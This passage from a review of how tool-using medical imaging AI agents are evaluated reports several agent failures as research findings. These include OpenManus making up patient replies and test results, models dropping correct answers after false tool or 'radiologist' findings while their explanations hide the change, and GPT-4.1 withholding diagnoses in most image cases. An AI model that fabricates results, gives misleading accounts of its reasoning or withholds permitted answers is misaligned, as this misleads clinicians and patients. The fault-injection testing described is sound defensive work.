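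The results for InternVL2.5-8B, one of the five, show why this run matters. At locating instruments, the model scored 10.6 points lower as an agent with tools than when it answered directly, even though the tools added 8.1 points in the matched comparison. If the two agent setups performed alike, the harness and its prompt lowered its score by almost 19 points. These figures are rough because the images for this task came from few videos. Still, a developer who saw such a pattern should repair the harness before replacing the tools.

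The comparison with direct answers has another weakness. The team chose most of the 952 test cases because models had done badly on them when answering directly. Scores on such cases tend to rise on a second attempt even if nothing has improved. The comparison between tools on and tools off avoids this problem, because the team did both runs after choosing the cases.

The gains also started from low scores. In the full agent setup, the best score for recognising actions was 27.6%, while always naming the most common action would have scored 30.0%.

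Agents actively used tools even in failed runs, calling the outlining tool in 69.8% of them, compared with 56.4% of successful runs. Library searches were somewhat more common in successful runs. Agents may call the outlining tool more often on difficult visual tasks, so the difference does not show that outlining caused the failures. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the tool returned no usable regions in at least 90% of action-recognition runs. GPT-4o-mini identified 76% of cases of "hold", the most common action, when it answered directly, but only 7% when it worked as an agent. The tool failed in those runs, but the model also failed to give answers that it could reach without the tool.

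### A general agent and the model inside it

Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, compared OpenManus, an open-source agent, with Llama-4, the language model that it ran on. OpenManus can browse the web, run code and edit files. One version also had a medical vision tool and prompts written for medical work. The team tested all three on AgentClinic's 120 image cases, which come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

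| Setup | Image supplied at the start | Image supplied on request | Tokens per case, image at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 25.0% | 30.0% | 25,136 |
| Standard OpenManus | 19.2% | 17.5% | 228,045 |
| OpenManus with the vision tool | 27.5% | 29.2% | 206,124 |

The agent solved 33 patients' cases (27.5%) and Llama-4 solved 30 (25.0%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the agent used about eight times as many tokens. The net gain of three could also combine larger changes in both directions. For example, the agent could have solved 20 cases that Llama-4 missed and failed 17 that Llama-4 solved. Evaluators should publish both counts, because the second shows how many patients would have been worse off with the agent.

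Standard OpenManus did worse than Llama-4 alone, so the vision tool and medical prompts may mainly have recovered performance lost by using the general harness. The team added both together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Liu and colleagues mainly blame weak image analysis tools and competition among the agent's tools.

They also found errors caused by neither a tool nor the choice of tool. In 97% of the simulated consultations based on medical exam questions, standard OpenManus made up a patient's reply or a test result at least once. A later filter blocked most of these. An evaluator who read only the agent's reasoning could mistake a made-up result for real tool output, so the test has to use the harness's record of tool calls.

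Evaluations should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 gave no diagnosis in more than 93% of the image cases, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its safety restrictions. Its accuracy of about 3% is therefore a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

OpenManus helped more with 862 difficult text questions, answering 30.3% correctly against 23.2% for Llama-4 alone, a significant difference. Web search can supply medical facts that the model lacks, but it may also turn up published exam questions with their answers. The agent used roughly 100 times as many tokens as Llama-4 alone. Llama-4 is no longer a leading model, and a stronger one might already know more of the facts or search more efficiently.

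### When tools have helped

Tools help most when they supply information that the model cannot obtain by itself. Much of the oncology agent's gain in completeness probably came from this. Chen and colleagues tested it more directly in DeepTumorVQA by changing what Qwen3.5-9B received:

| What Qwen3.5-9B received | All questions | Recognition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 38.5% | 58.4% | 29.3% |
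| Images and all tools, with correct outputs | 48.5% | 50.1% | 64.8% |
| Images and tools, but no measuring tool | 32.3% | 57.1% | 23.5% |
| Correct measurements as text, with no images or calls | 54.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |

The measuring tool accounts for the whole gain. Without it, the agent did worse than the model alone. Even with perfect tools, the agent scored about six points lower when it had to collect the measurements than when they were put straight into the prompt, partly because the untrained agents reached the eight-step limit on 17 to 18% of questions. This result depends on the model, however, since Meissa-4B did much worse with the measurements alone (33.0%) than as an agent with tools (46.0%).

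Tools that return more images for the model to interpret may not help. When Meissa-4B could only crop the scan and look up criteria, its accuracy fell from 38.2% to 31.5%, as it made up measurements from the crops. Tool outputs also need to be accurate. Random errors of about 10% in the measurements lowered Qwen3.5-9B's overall score to 38.3%, roughly its score from images alone. Real tools can still be accurate enough. The version of Meissa trained on example trajectories lost only 2.9 points when automatic outlines replaced expert ones, although Chen and colleagues are less sure of this result for lesions than for whole organs.

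Another way to isolate the tools' effect is to keep the same planner and change which tools it can call. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) did this with a model trained to use tools on medical images. The model scored 69.5% with only a zoom tool, 72.5% with only the segmentation model MedSAM, and 73.7% with only BiomedParse, another segmentation model. With both segmentation models, it scored 75.5%.

The benefit also depends on how well the model uses what it receives. In AgentClinic, a notebook that carried over between cases raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 19.7 points to 41.1%, while GPT-3.5 did worse with every aid Schmidgall and colleagues tried. Both models are several generations old. *ReflecTool* (2025) gave its agent a memory of successful runs and a step that checks tool use. The agent beat language models alone by more than 10 points, but other agents by only three.

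Checks in ordinary code can remove some planning errors without a better planner. *EchoMERIT* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart ultrasound agent whose harness checks for missing formulas, confused centimetres and millimetres, and conflicts between tools, then gives the planner up to two chances to correct a draft. A separate model adjusts the readings from the imaging tools, and a fixed memory supplies the planner with information about those tools' known weaknesses. With these additions and further training, a planner with 8 billion parameters improved from 56.6% to 70.3% on questions about full examinations, and invalid calls fell from 0.56 to 0.01 per question. Because the harness, the tool outputs and the planner all changed, the total gain does not show which change mattered most.

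EchoMERIT's scores also cannot be compared directly with those of models without tools, because an agent's correct answer counted only if it cited relevant evidence, while a model without tools just had to answer correctly. Stricter scoring can lower an agent's score by many points. On Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench*, which has 750 cases based on real patient records, agents lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points when a correct verdict counted only if they had avoided a list of prohibited shortcuts. To measure the effect of tools, evaluators should therefore score answers alone in every run and report evidence quality separately.

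## Checking answers against evidence in the full study

Many tests of medical agents, including Ferber and colleagues' test of their oncology agent, start from images that someone has already chosen. In a clinic, a radiologist opens a scan of perhaps several hundred slices and has to find the lesion first. To test an agent on the whole job, an evaluator has to supply the complete scan or slide and check both the agent's conclusion and where it found its evidence.

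### What a pre-selected image leaves out

*XGLASS* (2026), which describes a method for ranking CT slices, states that public datasets pairing medical images with text usually represent a CT or MRI scan by single slices that experts picked because they show the finding. This removes the step of finding the abnormality, where radiologists make most of their errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to missing an abnormality that was visible in hindsight, and the other 20–40% to misjudging one they had noticed.

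*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* further divides misses into search errors, in which the reader's eyes never land on the finding; recognition errors, in which they pass over it briefly; and decision errors, in which the reader examines it and dismisses it. A model that receives the right slice can still make recognition and decision errors, but it has far less to search. Sending it every slice is not an easy fix. In the *XGLASS* tests, running a model only on the top-ranked slices instead of all of them cut model calls by 87.5% and raised F1 by up to 11.3 points.

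A model can also score well without using the image much. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* reports a test of GPT-5, since superseded, on 128 four-option questions that pathologists wrote about whole slides. It got 57.0% right when it could move around the slide and 45.3% from the text of the questions alone, where random guessing would give 25%. A skewed answer key can make the problem worse. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a set of 80 hard X-rays on which the correct answer is always "yes". Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on this set, but a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The same program would score 50% on the study's balanced set.

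### MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench

*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* describes a harness and a benchmark for testing agents on complete studies. MedOpenClaw, the harness, lets a vision-language model operate 3D Slicer to view scans and QuPath to view pathology slides. The model can choose a series, scroll, zoom, adjust the contrast and overlay two scans. It can also save a view or convert a point on the screen into a position in the body. Some tests add segmentation and registration tools.

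The model can call only these named actions. 3D Slicer has a built-in Python console, but MedOpenClaw doesn't let the agent use it, because arbitrary code would be less secure and harder to audit. The harness logs each call with its arguments, the resulting viewer state and any files it produced, so people can replay the run.

The MedFlowBench benchmark has five families of tasks. One of them includes PET scans, which show how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer.

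| Task | Cases | Answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI before surgery | 495 | One of six diagnoses | Three slice positions, one per viewing direction, within the tumour's extent |
| Brain MRI on two dates | 139 | One of four categories of treatment response | Correct yes-or-no entries about the lesions at follow-up |
| Lung PET/CT | 162 | Tumour site, two staging categories, tissue type and grade | Three correct slice positions and a point inside the tumour |
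| Breast tissue slide | 113 | One of seven diagnoses | A point in a region annotated with the correct diagnosis, unless the slide is normal |
| Lymph-node slide | 550 | Whether there is a tumour, and the size category of the largest deposit | A point inside the annotated tumour, if there is one |

The Strict score equals the answer score if the evidence passes, and zero if it doesn't. On PET/CT, an agent that gets three of the five labels right scores 0.6 with correct evidence and 0 without it. Ordinary code checks the evidence against hidden outlines and labels. Where the data allow, a separate localisation score is the share of cases in which the agent's point falls inside the lesion.

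#### One episode

In a published example, an agent has to diagnose a brain tumour from an MRI study with several sequences, which are series of images taken with different scanner settings.

1. The harness opens the study and sends the model the question, a list of the sequences and a starting view from each of three directions.
2. The model selects a sequence taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes active tumour look bright, and another called FLAIR, which shows swelling well.
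3. It overlays the two and scrolls until it reaches the main lesion.
4. It picks a point in the lesion. A tool converts the point into millimetres along the left–right, back–front and foot–head axes.
5. It returns the diagnosis and the position.

The model has at most 20 rounds of tool calls. To score a case like this, the benchmark's code compares the reported slice positions with the hidden outline. The check is fairly loose because the three ranges together form a box around the tumour, so a position in a corner of the box would pass even if it lay in healthy tissue. On this task, the exact point affects only the localisation score.

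### Right answers without the evidence

The table gives the answer score and then the Strict score for four models, with no segmentation or registration tools. All four have successors.

| Model | Brain MRI before surgery | Brain MRI on two dates | Lung PET/CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.55 / 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.01 |
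| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.35 / 0.01 |

On brain MRI before surgery, nearly all of Gemini's correct answers came with correct evidence. It placed its point inside the tumour in 96% of cases, so most of its errors were in diagnosis. Its answer score of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks because every patient in the dataset has a diffuse glioma. Only two of the six options can therefore be right, and always choosing the more common one would score at least 0.50.

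The gap was widest on PET/CT, where GPT-5.5 named the correct part of the lung in 50% of cases but put its point inside the tumour in only 7%. Some of its other correct labels may reflect knowledge of which cancers are common. For instance, it gave the correct tumour grade from the scans in 43% of cases, although a pathologist normally determines grade with a microscope.

On cases with scans from two dates, even the answer scores were not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shared the best Strict score, 0.18. Qwen scored zero on three of the six evidence entries, but the check covers only the entries that are scorable for a given case, so Qwen can only have passed cases where those three did not count. A Strict score of 0.18 therefore does not mean that a model could reliably spot new lesions.

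The gap was similar on pathology slides. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.34 to 0.15 on breast tissue and from 0.26 to 0.12 on lymph nodes when its evidence had to be correct.

A separate experiment limited how many operations Gemini could use. On PET/CT, its answer score was 0.55 with one operation and 0.54 with up to ten, while its localisation score rose from 0.02 to 0.28. Localisation was bound to be poor with one operation, because the agent could hardly both move to the tumour and convert a point on it. But the nearly unchanged answer score shows that the agent got almost no credit there for searching the scan.

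### What extra tools changed

The segmentation model VISTA3D can outline a lung tumour in a single call. With access to it, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.21 to 0.48 for localisation on PET/CT, from 0.50 to 0.61 for answers and from 0.14 to 0.22 on Strict. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained more in localisation, from 0.01 to 0.36, but its Strict score stayed at 0.01. Any slice through a point inside the tumour also cuts through the tumour, so Qwen should have been able to pass the slice check by copying the coordinates of its point. It evidently didn't do this, which an agent developer could fix with a few lines of code.

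Results were mixed when the agent had to choose the scan, a starting point and the settings for segmentation. Gemini's localisation score rose to 0.36 on PET/CT but fell from 0.96 to 0.87 on brain MRI, where it already found most tumours without help.

Aligning the scans from the two dates (registration) helped little. Compared with a run on unaligned scans, Gemini's Strict score stayed at 0.06 and its answer score fell by 0.01, while Qwen's Strict score rose by 0.08, to 0.21. When an agent repeated one case ten times, it completed the expected sequence of calculating the alignment, applying it to the follow-up scan and overlaying the two scans in only three runs. Sequence matching can mark valid alternatives as failures, but in some of the other seven runs the agent overlaid a follow-up scan it had never aligned, which is an error whatever method it was using.

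Segmentation was also unstable. Over ten runs on one brain scan, some masks covered a small area that looked like tumour, others spread across healthy tissue, and two runs produced no mask.

### How agents went wrong in the viewer

In one PET/CT case, VISTA3D first produced an outline centred less than 2 mm from the centre of the tumour, but the agent discarded it. The agent scrolled elsewhere, picked a point on the other side of the chest and ran VISTA3D again from there. It treated the new outline as confirmation. Its final position was about 21 cm from the tumour, and four of its five labels were wrong.

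Agents can misuse a tool on pathology slides in the same way. *Navigating Gigapixel* gave GPT-5 access to CONCH, a model that scores how well text matches an image. GPT-5's accuracy at choosing among 30 cancer types fell from 32.3% to 18.6%, although its accuracy at recognising organs rose from 54.1% to 63.7%. In some runs, the agent proposed a wrong diagnosis and used CONCH to reinforce it.

**Measuring without a lesion boundary.** Another agent drew a box on a brain scan and reused the same screen coordinates on the scan from the other date, at a different slice position. It had no outline of either lesion, but it used these boxes to report lesion diameters to a tenth of a millimetre and a 119% increase in the tumour's size. It concluded that the disease had progressed, while the expert had recorded a partial response.

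An agent can lose track of the question over a series of tool calls. One agent had to compare scans from two dates to assess treatment response. It first aligned the contrast-enhanced scans correctly, but then applied that alignment to the FLAIR scan, aligned two sequences from the same date with each other, and ended up comparing FLAIR images. Each call looked reasonable by itself, but the final comparison did not answer the question.

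In a fourth case, an agent described registered contrast-enhanced scans while the viewer showed FLAIR. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* presents this as the agent's failure to manage the viewer. But in the log, the agent requested the contrast-enhanced alignment and the software applied the FLAIR one, so the harness seems to have been at fault too. The agent should still have noticed the mismatch, because it later called a tool that listed the alignment each scan was using.

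Maksudov and colleagues found that models had a different main weakness on ABRA, their radiology viewer benchmark. Models did very badly at outlining lesions on real scans, but their scores on the same task rose to between 0.69 and 1.00 when a simulated detector supplied the lesion, so they could draw the outline once they knew where it belonged. Software errors may have been more prominent in MedFlowBench because registration takes several steps that each depend on the last, whereas outlining a lesion takes only a few independent steps. In both benchmarks, agents did much better at localisation when a tool supplied the lesion's position.

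### Operating a simulated scanner

MedFlowBench gives the agent scans that already exist. If the scanner operator left out part of an organ, the agent cannot find a lesion in that part. *MedImageOSWorld* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can acquire the right images.

The benchmark, from October 2026, simulates CT, MRI and ultrasound consoles. The agent receives screenshots and acts through a mouse and keyboard. The patients are digital models of human anatomy in which each organ's exact position is known, so the scoring software can measure how much of the organ the agent captured.

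The 49 tasks span seven levels, from L0 to L6. L0 and L1 cover basic console operation, and L2 covers reading the screen. L3 introduces geometric planning, such as setting a scan range that covers the lungs. L4 to L6 add physical constraints, adjustments based on newly acquired images, and recovery from a faulty scan.

Long and colleagues report three scores, each out of 100: the success rate, the share of workflow steps completed and the quality of the acquired images. The success rate gives harder levels more weight, so a task at L6 counts seven times as much as one at L0.

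| Agent | Success | Workflow progress | Acquisition quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 34.5 | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.1 | 83.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.0 | 74.5 | 42.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B was the best of 11 open models. The two proprietary models ran on fewer digital patients and with different harnesses, so the size of their lead over Qwen is approximate. GPT-6 Sol now has a successor.

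Success rates fell most sharply at L3, geometric planning. The best open model at each of the three lower levels succeeded on 79–90% of tasks, but no open model exceeded 12% at L3, where the agent has to turn 2D images into a position, angle and extent accurate to within millimetres. Long and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether the agent had misread the anatomy, converted the coordinates wrongly or used the wrong control. CT was hard even for the proprietary models, with success rates of 10.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 1.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

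Agents often looked at a bad scan without fixing it. In the CT recovery tasks, the original scan had cut off part of the target. Two of the stronger open models accepted the prompt to repeat the scan, but neither corrected the scan range in 360 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes changed scans that were fine, as it did in all ten of the higher-level kidney MRI runs where the original scan was fine. Four weaker models often got stuck on CT, spending at least 200 of their 400 steps repeating a single click.

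### What a failed check can mean

An agent can fail an evidence check even when it has done something useful. In the hardest kidney MRI tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 restored full coverage of both kidneys in all 12 faulty cases, but it failed every one because it had not changed the setting that caused the fault. Requiring that change makes sense when testing whether the agent can diagnose the fault, but the new scan might still be adequate for the patient.

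MedFlowBench's coordinate check also treats a point just outside a small tumour the same as a point in the other lung. GPT-5.5 named the right part of the lung far more often than it hit the tumour, so some of its failures may have been near misses. Reporting the distance to the lesion in millimetres would distinguish these from searches in the wrong place. The viewer may have caused other failures. When GPT-5.5 received each PET/CT study as a single grid of slices, its Strict score rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and its localisation from 0.07 to 0.23. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the grid, so the viewer does not explain every model's low score.

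The reference can be wrong or incomplete too. In *The LUMIERE dataset*, Suter, Knecht and colleagues (2022) explain that one neuroradiologist with 14 years of experience assigned the response categories for brain MRI on two dates. In *Automated RANO 2.0-Aligned Response Assessment for Glioblastoma Clinical Trials*, Siakallis and Bisdas (2026) compared a rule-based program with the same ratings. They treated the ratings as a point of comparison rather than a reference standard agreed by several readers. The program started from ready-made tumour outlines but still had only limited agreement with the expert on the response category.

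MedFlowBench also gives the agent scans from only two dates. RANO, the brain tumour counterpart of RECIST, can measure progression from the smallest earlier tumour size, so the correct category may depend on a scan that the agent never received, like the missing May scan in the invented liver case.

Outside medicine, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks are wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, they reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents using websites and desktop software, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts to be wrong. The checker had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the 150 cases, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The error rate ranged from none of 24 failures on one benchmark to about 22% on two others, so a medical benchmark would need its own review. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't show how often the checkers passed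 a bad run.

In MedFlowBench, a pass shows that the agent pointed to the right place, but not that its diagnosis depended on what it saw there. It could have found the tumour and then guessed the most common type. An evaluator could test for this by masking the tumour in the scan and running the case again. If the agent gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence, it probably relied little on the image evidence.

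## Testing and limiting the effects of wrong tool outputs

A segmentation model that outlines a cyst instead of a tumour still returns a mask, a volume and a status of "completed". The effect of this error depends on how the agent uses the result. Testers can study this with fault injection, in which they deliberately make a tool fail or return false output and record how the agent responds.

### Fault injection step by step

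The basic test measures how often false output makes an agent give up a correct answer:

1. Give the agent the case without the tool and save its answer.
2. Return to that saved answer and deliver a false finding, for example that a scan shows no tumour when it does.
3. Let the agent answer again.
4. Take the cases that it got right in step 1 and count how many it now gets wrong.

```
Commission-error rate = correct answers abandoned / correct answers beforehand
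```

The term "commission error" comes from research on pilots who followed faulty automated cues, and radiologists make the same error. Testers should also repeat step 2 with a correct finding. This measures how much the tool helps when it is right. It also identifies agents that ignore the tool, because they give the same answer whether the finding is correct or wrong.

The false output should resemble a mistake the tool could make. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from 3D imaging. A wrong mask can change an estimate of volume or radiation dose, and a poor registration can change the assessment of treatment response. In the invented liver case, a tester could change the June diameter from 33 mm to 40 mm, then see whether the agent reports progression or measures the outline again.

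An agent may also use a false output before it receives any evidence against it, even if it could have obtained that evidence first. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 1,191 runs with simulated airline and retail services. In one type of fault, the tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it had not, and the agent could discover the error by opening the booking again. Across all fault types, the agent relied on the false output and also received evidence against it at some point in 44 runs. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of them. Counting all 44 as failures to heed evidence would misclassify the other 27, so testers need to record when the evidence appeared as well as what the agent finally did.

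### Twenty radiology questions with false findings

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) report a small pilot they ran in August 2026. They drew 20 yes-or-no questions at random from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about radiology images. Four Claude models first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave each model the opposite of the correct finding, either as the output of an image analysis tool that the model could call or as a sentence in the prompt attributed to a radiologist. The prompts did not warn that a finding might be false.

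| Model | Correct beforehand | Abandoned after false tool output | Abandoned after false claim from "a radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The higher-tier models were much better at resisting the tool's wrong output, but only slightly better at resisting the radiologist's claim. Opus 5.5 has since succeeded Opus 5, the top model in the pilot.

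Accuracy without the tool fell from 90% for Haiku 4.5 to 72% for Opus 5, so skill at reading images does not explain why the higher-tier models were more resistant to wrong tool outputs. They seem to have made less use of the tool altogether. Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong in 16 of 18 cases, while Haiku 4.5 did so in four of 20. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it did not receive the false finding in those cases. Its error rate was 20% across all 15 cases, but 37.5% in the eight where it called the tool.

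The models' explanations almost never mentioned the disagreement. Roy and colleagues had Sonnet 5 label every explanation, and nobody checked its labels by hand. It found no mention of a disagreement in ten of the 11 combinations of model and test condition that contained abandoned answers, and found two mentions in 13 explanations in the other. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had a normal curve, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After the radiologist's claim, it described overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A reader who saw only the second explanation would assume that the model had found these signs on the image.

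The pilot is too small to give reliable error rates. Each rate is based on 13 to 18 cases, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and the team stopped far short of the 251 cases it had planned. All the models came from one company, and they used different settings for extended reasoning. The difference between the tool and the radiologist was statistically significant only for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

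The pilot also does not establish that the models give more weight to radiologists than to software. The models always received the radiologist's claim, as ordinary prose, but they received the tool's finding only if they called the tool, and then as structured data. They may have responded to the format, or agreed with whatever the user's message contained. A tester could separate these explanations by putting the tool's finding in the prompt as prose and having a tool return the radiologist's claim.

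Other work makes simple agreement with the user a plausible explanation. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) describes vision-language models that drop correct answers when a user confidently asserts a wrong one, and cites rates above 90% for some model families. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays with five sources of added clinical context. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, moved relatively few answers towards the wrong finding, although they may have suggested it less clearly than text would. Roy and colleagues warn that a test which falsifies only tool outputs may overstate how well a hospital agent resists false information, because the agent also reads old reports and notes.

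### Web search, summaries and code

In a larger study from September 2026, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues used general-purpose tools. They took real tool outputs and changed only the part that answered the question. In search results, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The second tool was another language model that gave the agent only a summary of a document, and they altered one main claim in each summary. The third tool ran code, and they multiplied or divided its result by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

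| Tool | Test material | Adopted the false output | Adopted it on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 45 documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 300 calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over 14 models, several of which have successors. Adopting a false output can be reasonable, since a model often needs a search to answer a question about recent events. The last column is stronger evidence of overreliance. For instance, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given false search results.

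More capable models had the same problem. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false answers. They adopted 33% to 40% of the false answers on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Errors also passed from one tool to the next. In tasks where six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from about 98–99% to 20–26% when both tools returned false results.

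Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false output mentioned a problem, and most of those came from one model. In the code test, two Qwen models noted a conflict in their internal reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they went on to report the false number, and most of those runs also mentioned the correct number. A harness could search the reasoning for such remarks and alert the user, but only if the developer made the full reasoning available. OpenAI's reasoning summaries for two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of the comparable runs.

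Yang and colleagues also varied how the false information reached six of the models. In the code test, the models adopted 40.2% of false results from the tool but only 1.8% of those from the user. In the radiology pilot, by contrast, false information was less likely to be adopted when it came from the tool. With web search, the two rates were nearly equal. Testers therefore cannot assume that an agent that resists false claims in one form will resist them in another.

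### Errors that real segmentation tools make

Invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, used real mistakes that three segmentation models made when outlining the optic disc and cup in 400 photographs of the back of the eye. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, received each model's outlines and cup-to-disc ratio, then decided whether the patient had glaucoma.

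The team counted an output as wrong if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. The agent was right in 83% of cases when all three outputs were correct, in 61% when one was wrong, and in fewer than half when two or three were wrong. It always received three outputs, so a longer prompt cannot explain the decline.

Adding the tools turned 178 of the 400 answers from right to wrong, but balanced accuracy, which weights patients with and without glaucoma equally, fell only from 63.6% to 62.7%. The tools must therefore also have corrected enough answers to nearly offset the loss on this measure. An evaluator who compared only the two balanced accuracies would conclude that the tools made almost no difference.

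### How accurate a tool has to be

Whether a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong and how the agent responds. Suppose a correct output raises the agent's accuracy by G percentage points, a wrong output lowers it by L points, and the tool is wrong in a share e of cases. Then:

```
Average change in accuracy = (1 - e) × G - e × L
Break-even error rate      = G / (G + L)
```

The tool helps only if its error rate is below the break-even rate.

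In the radiology pilot, Haiku 4.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly without the tool and abandoned 83.3% of those answers when the tool was wrong. The loss, L, is therefore 0.90 × 83.3 = 75 points. The gain, G, can be at most 10 points, because only 10% of the answers were wrong without the tool. The break-even rate is therefore at most 10/85, or about 12%. This figure is an illustration based on 20 questions, not a threshold that a hospital could use.

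For an agent that always follows its tool, the break-even rate (the tool error rate at which gains and losses cancel out) equals the agent's own error rate without the tool. If the agent's unaided accuracy is A%, correct tool outputs raise it by 100 − A points and wrong ones lower it by A points, so the break-even rate is 100 − A percent. Such an agent can therefore gain a lot on questions it often gets wrong, but needs a very accurate tool on questions it already answers well.

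Opus 5 is close to the opposite extreme. False outputs lowered its score by one answer in 18. Its answers differed between correct and false outputs in only two cases, so correct outputs can have raised its score by at most one. Opus 5 had got five of the 18 questions wrong, so it had room to improve. The break-even rate could be as high as 50%, but a tool with so little influence is hardly worth running.

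The formula assumes that the tool's errors are spread evenly over the cases. A real tool may fail mainly on poor images that the agent also misreads. Its errors then do less damage, but its correct outputs are also less useful. The formula also treats all wrong answers alike. If a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, G and L should measure the expected benefit and harm to patients instead of accuracy.

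### Telling the agent to verify

The easiest remedy is to instruct models to verify automated findings against the image. In the radiology pilot, this lowered the commission-error rate from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. The rate for Opus 5 stayed at 7.7%. None of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

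For Haiku 4.5, the instruction would reduce L from 75 to 45 points. If G stayed at 10, the break-even error rate would rise from 12% to 18%. But the instruction may also make the agent rely less on correct outputs. If it halved G, the break-even rate would be 10%, slightly worse than the 12% without the instruction. The pilot tested the instruction only with false findings, so it cannot show whether G would fall.

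Yang and colleagues tested both sides, using three instructions and six models. The table shows the share of false outputs that the models adopted.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare outputs with what you already know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting outputs with further tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

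Comparing outputs with prior knowledge worked best for search and summaries. However, when the tool's output was correct, this method lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for summaries. Verification is the better default because it maintained accuracy when outputs were correct, though the models still adopted 70% of the false search results.

Asking a model to judge its own answer is less promising. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to medical image questions. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. When a model revised its answers over five rounds based on such checks, the number of accepted wrong answers grew.

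#### Labels, training and internal signals

In tests by Yang and colleagues, labelling search results as unreliable reduced adoption of false outputs only from 75.4% to 70.3%. The most effective training method showed a model pairs of responses, one that resisted a false output and one that adopted it, and rewarded the first. This lowered adoption by 4.7 points in one model but also reduced accuracy with correct outputs by 1.7 points.

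In three open models, the internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, contained enough information for a simple classifier to separate false code results from correct ones almost perfectly. To use this information, the team pushed the activations in the direction associated with false outputs. The models then generally adopted false results less often, but they did not reliably give the correct answer instead, and a strong push reduced accuracy even when the tool was right.

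### A separate checker

In the glaucoma study, Zhang and colleagues used a separate checker to decide which tool outputs reach the model that answers. The checker receives the patient's image and all the tool outputs. Each output includes its evidence, such as an outline drawn over the photograph, which the checker can compare with the image. It never receives the answering model's tentative answer, so it cannot favour outputs that agree with that answer. Both roles use Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training.

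The table gives balanced accuracy for the two imaging tasks and ordinary accuracy for the text questions.

| Tool outputs passed on | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Medical text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| As many as the checker accepts, but picked at random | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Those the checker accepts | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

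On every task, removing outputs at random did worse than removing the same number with the checker, so the checker's benefit cannot be only that the model has less to read. The checker made a large difference for glaucoma, where the tools were often wrong, and a small one for the other two tasks, where most outputs were useful.

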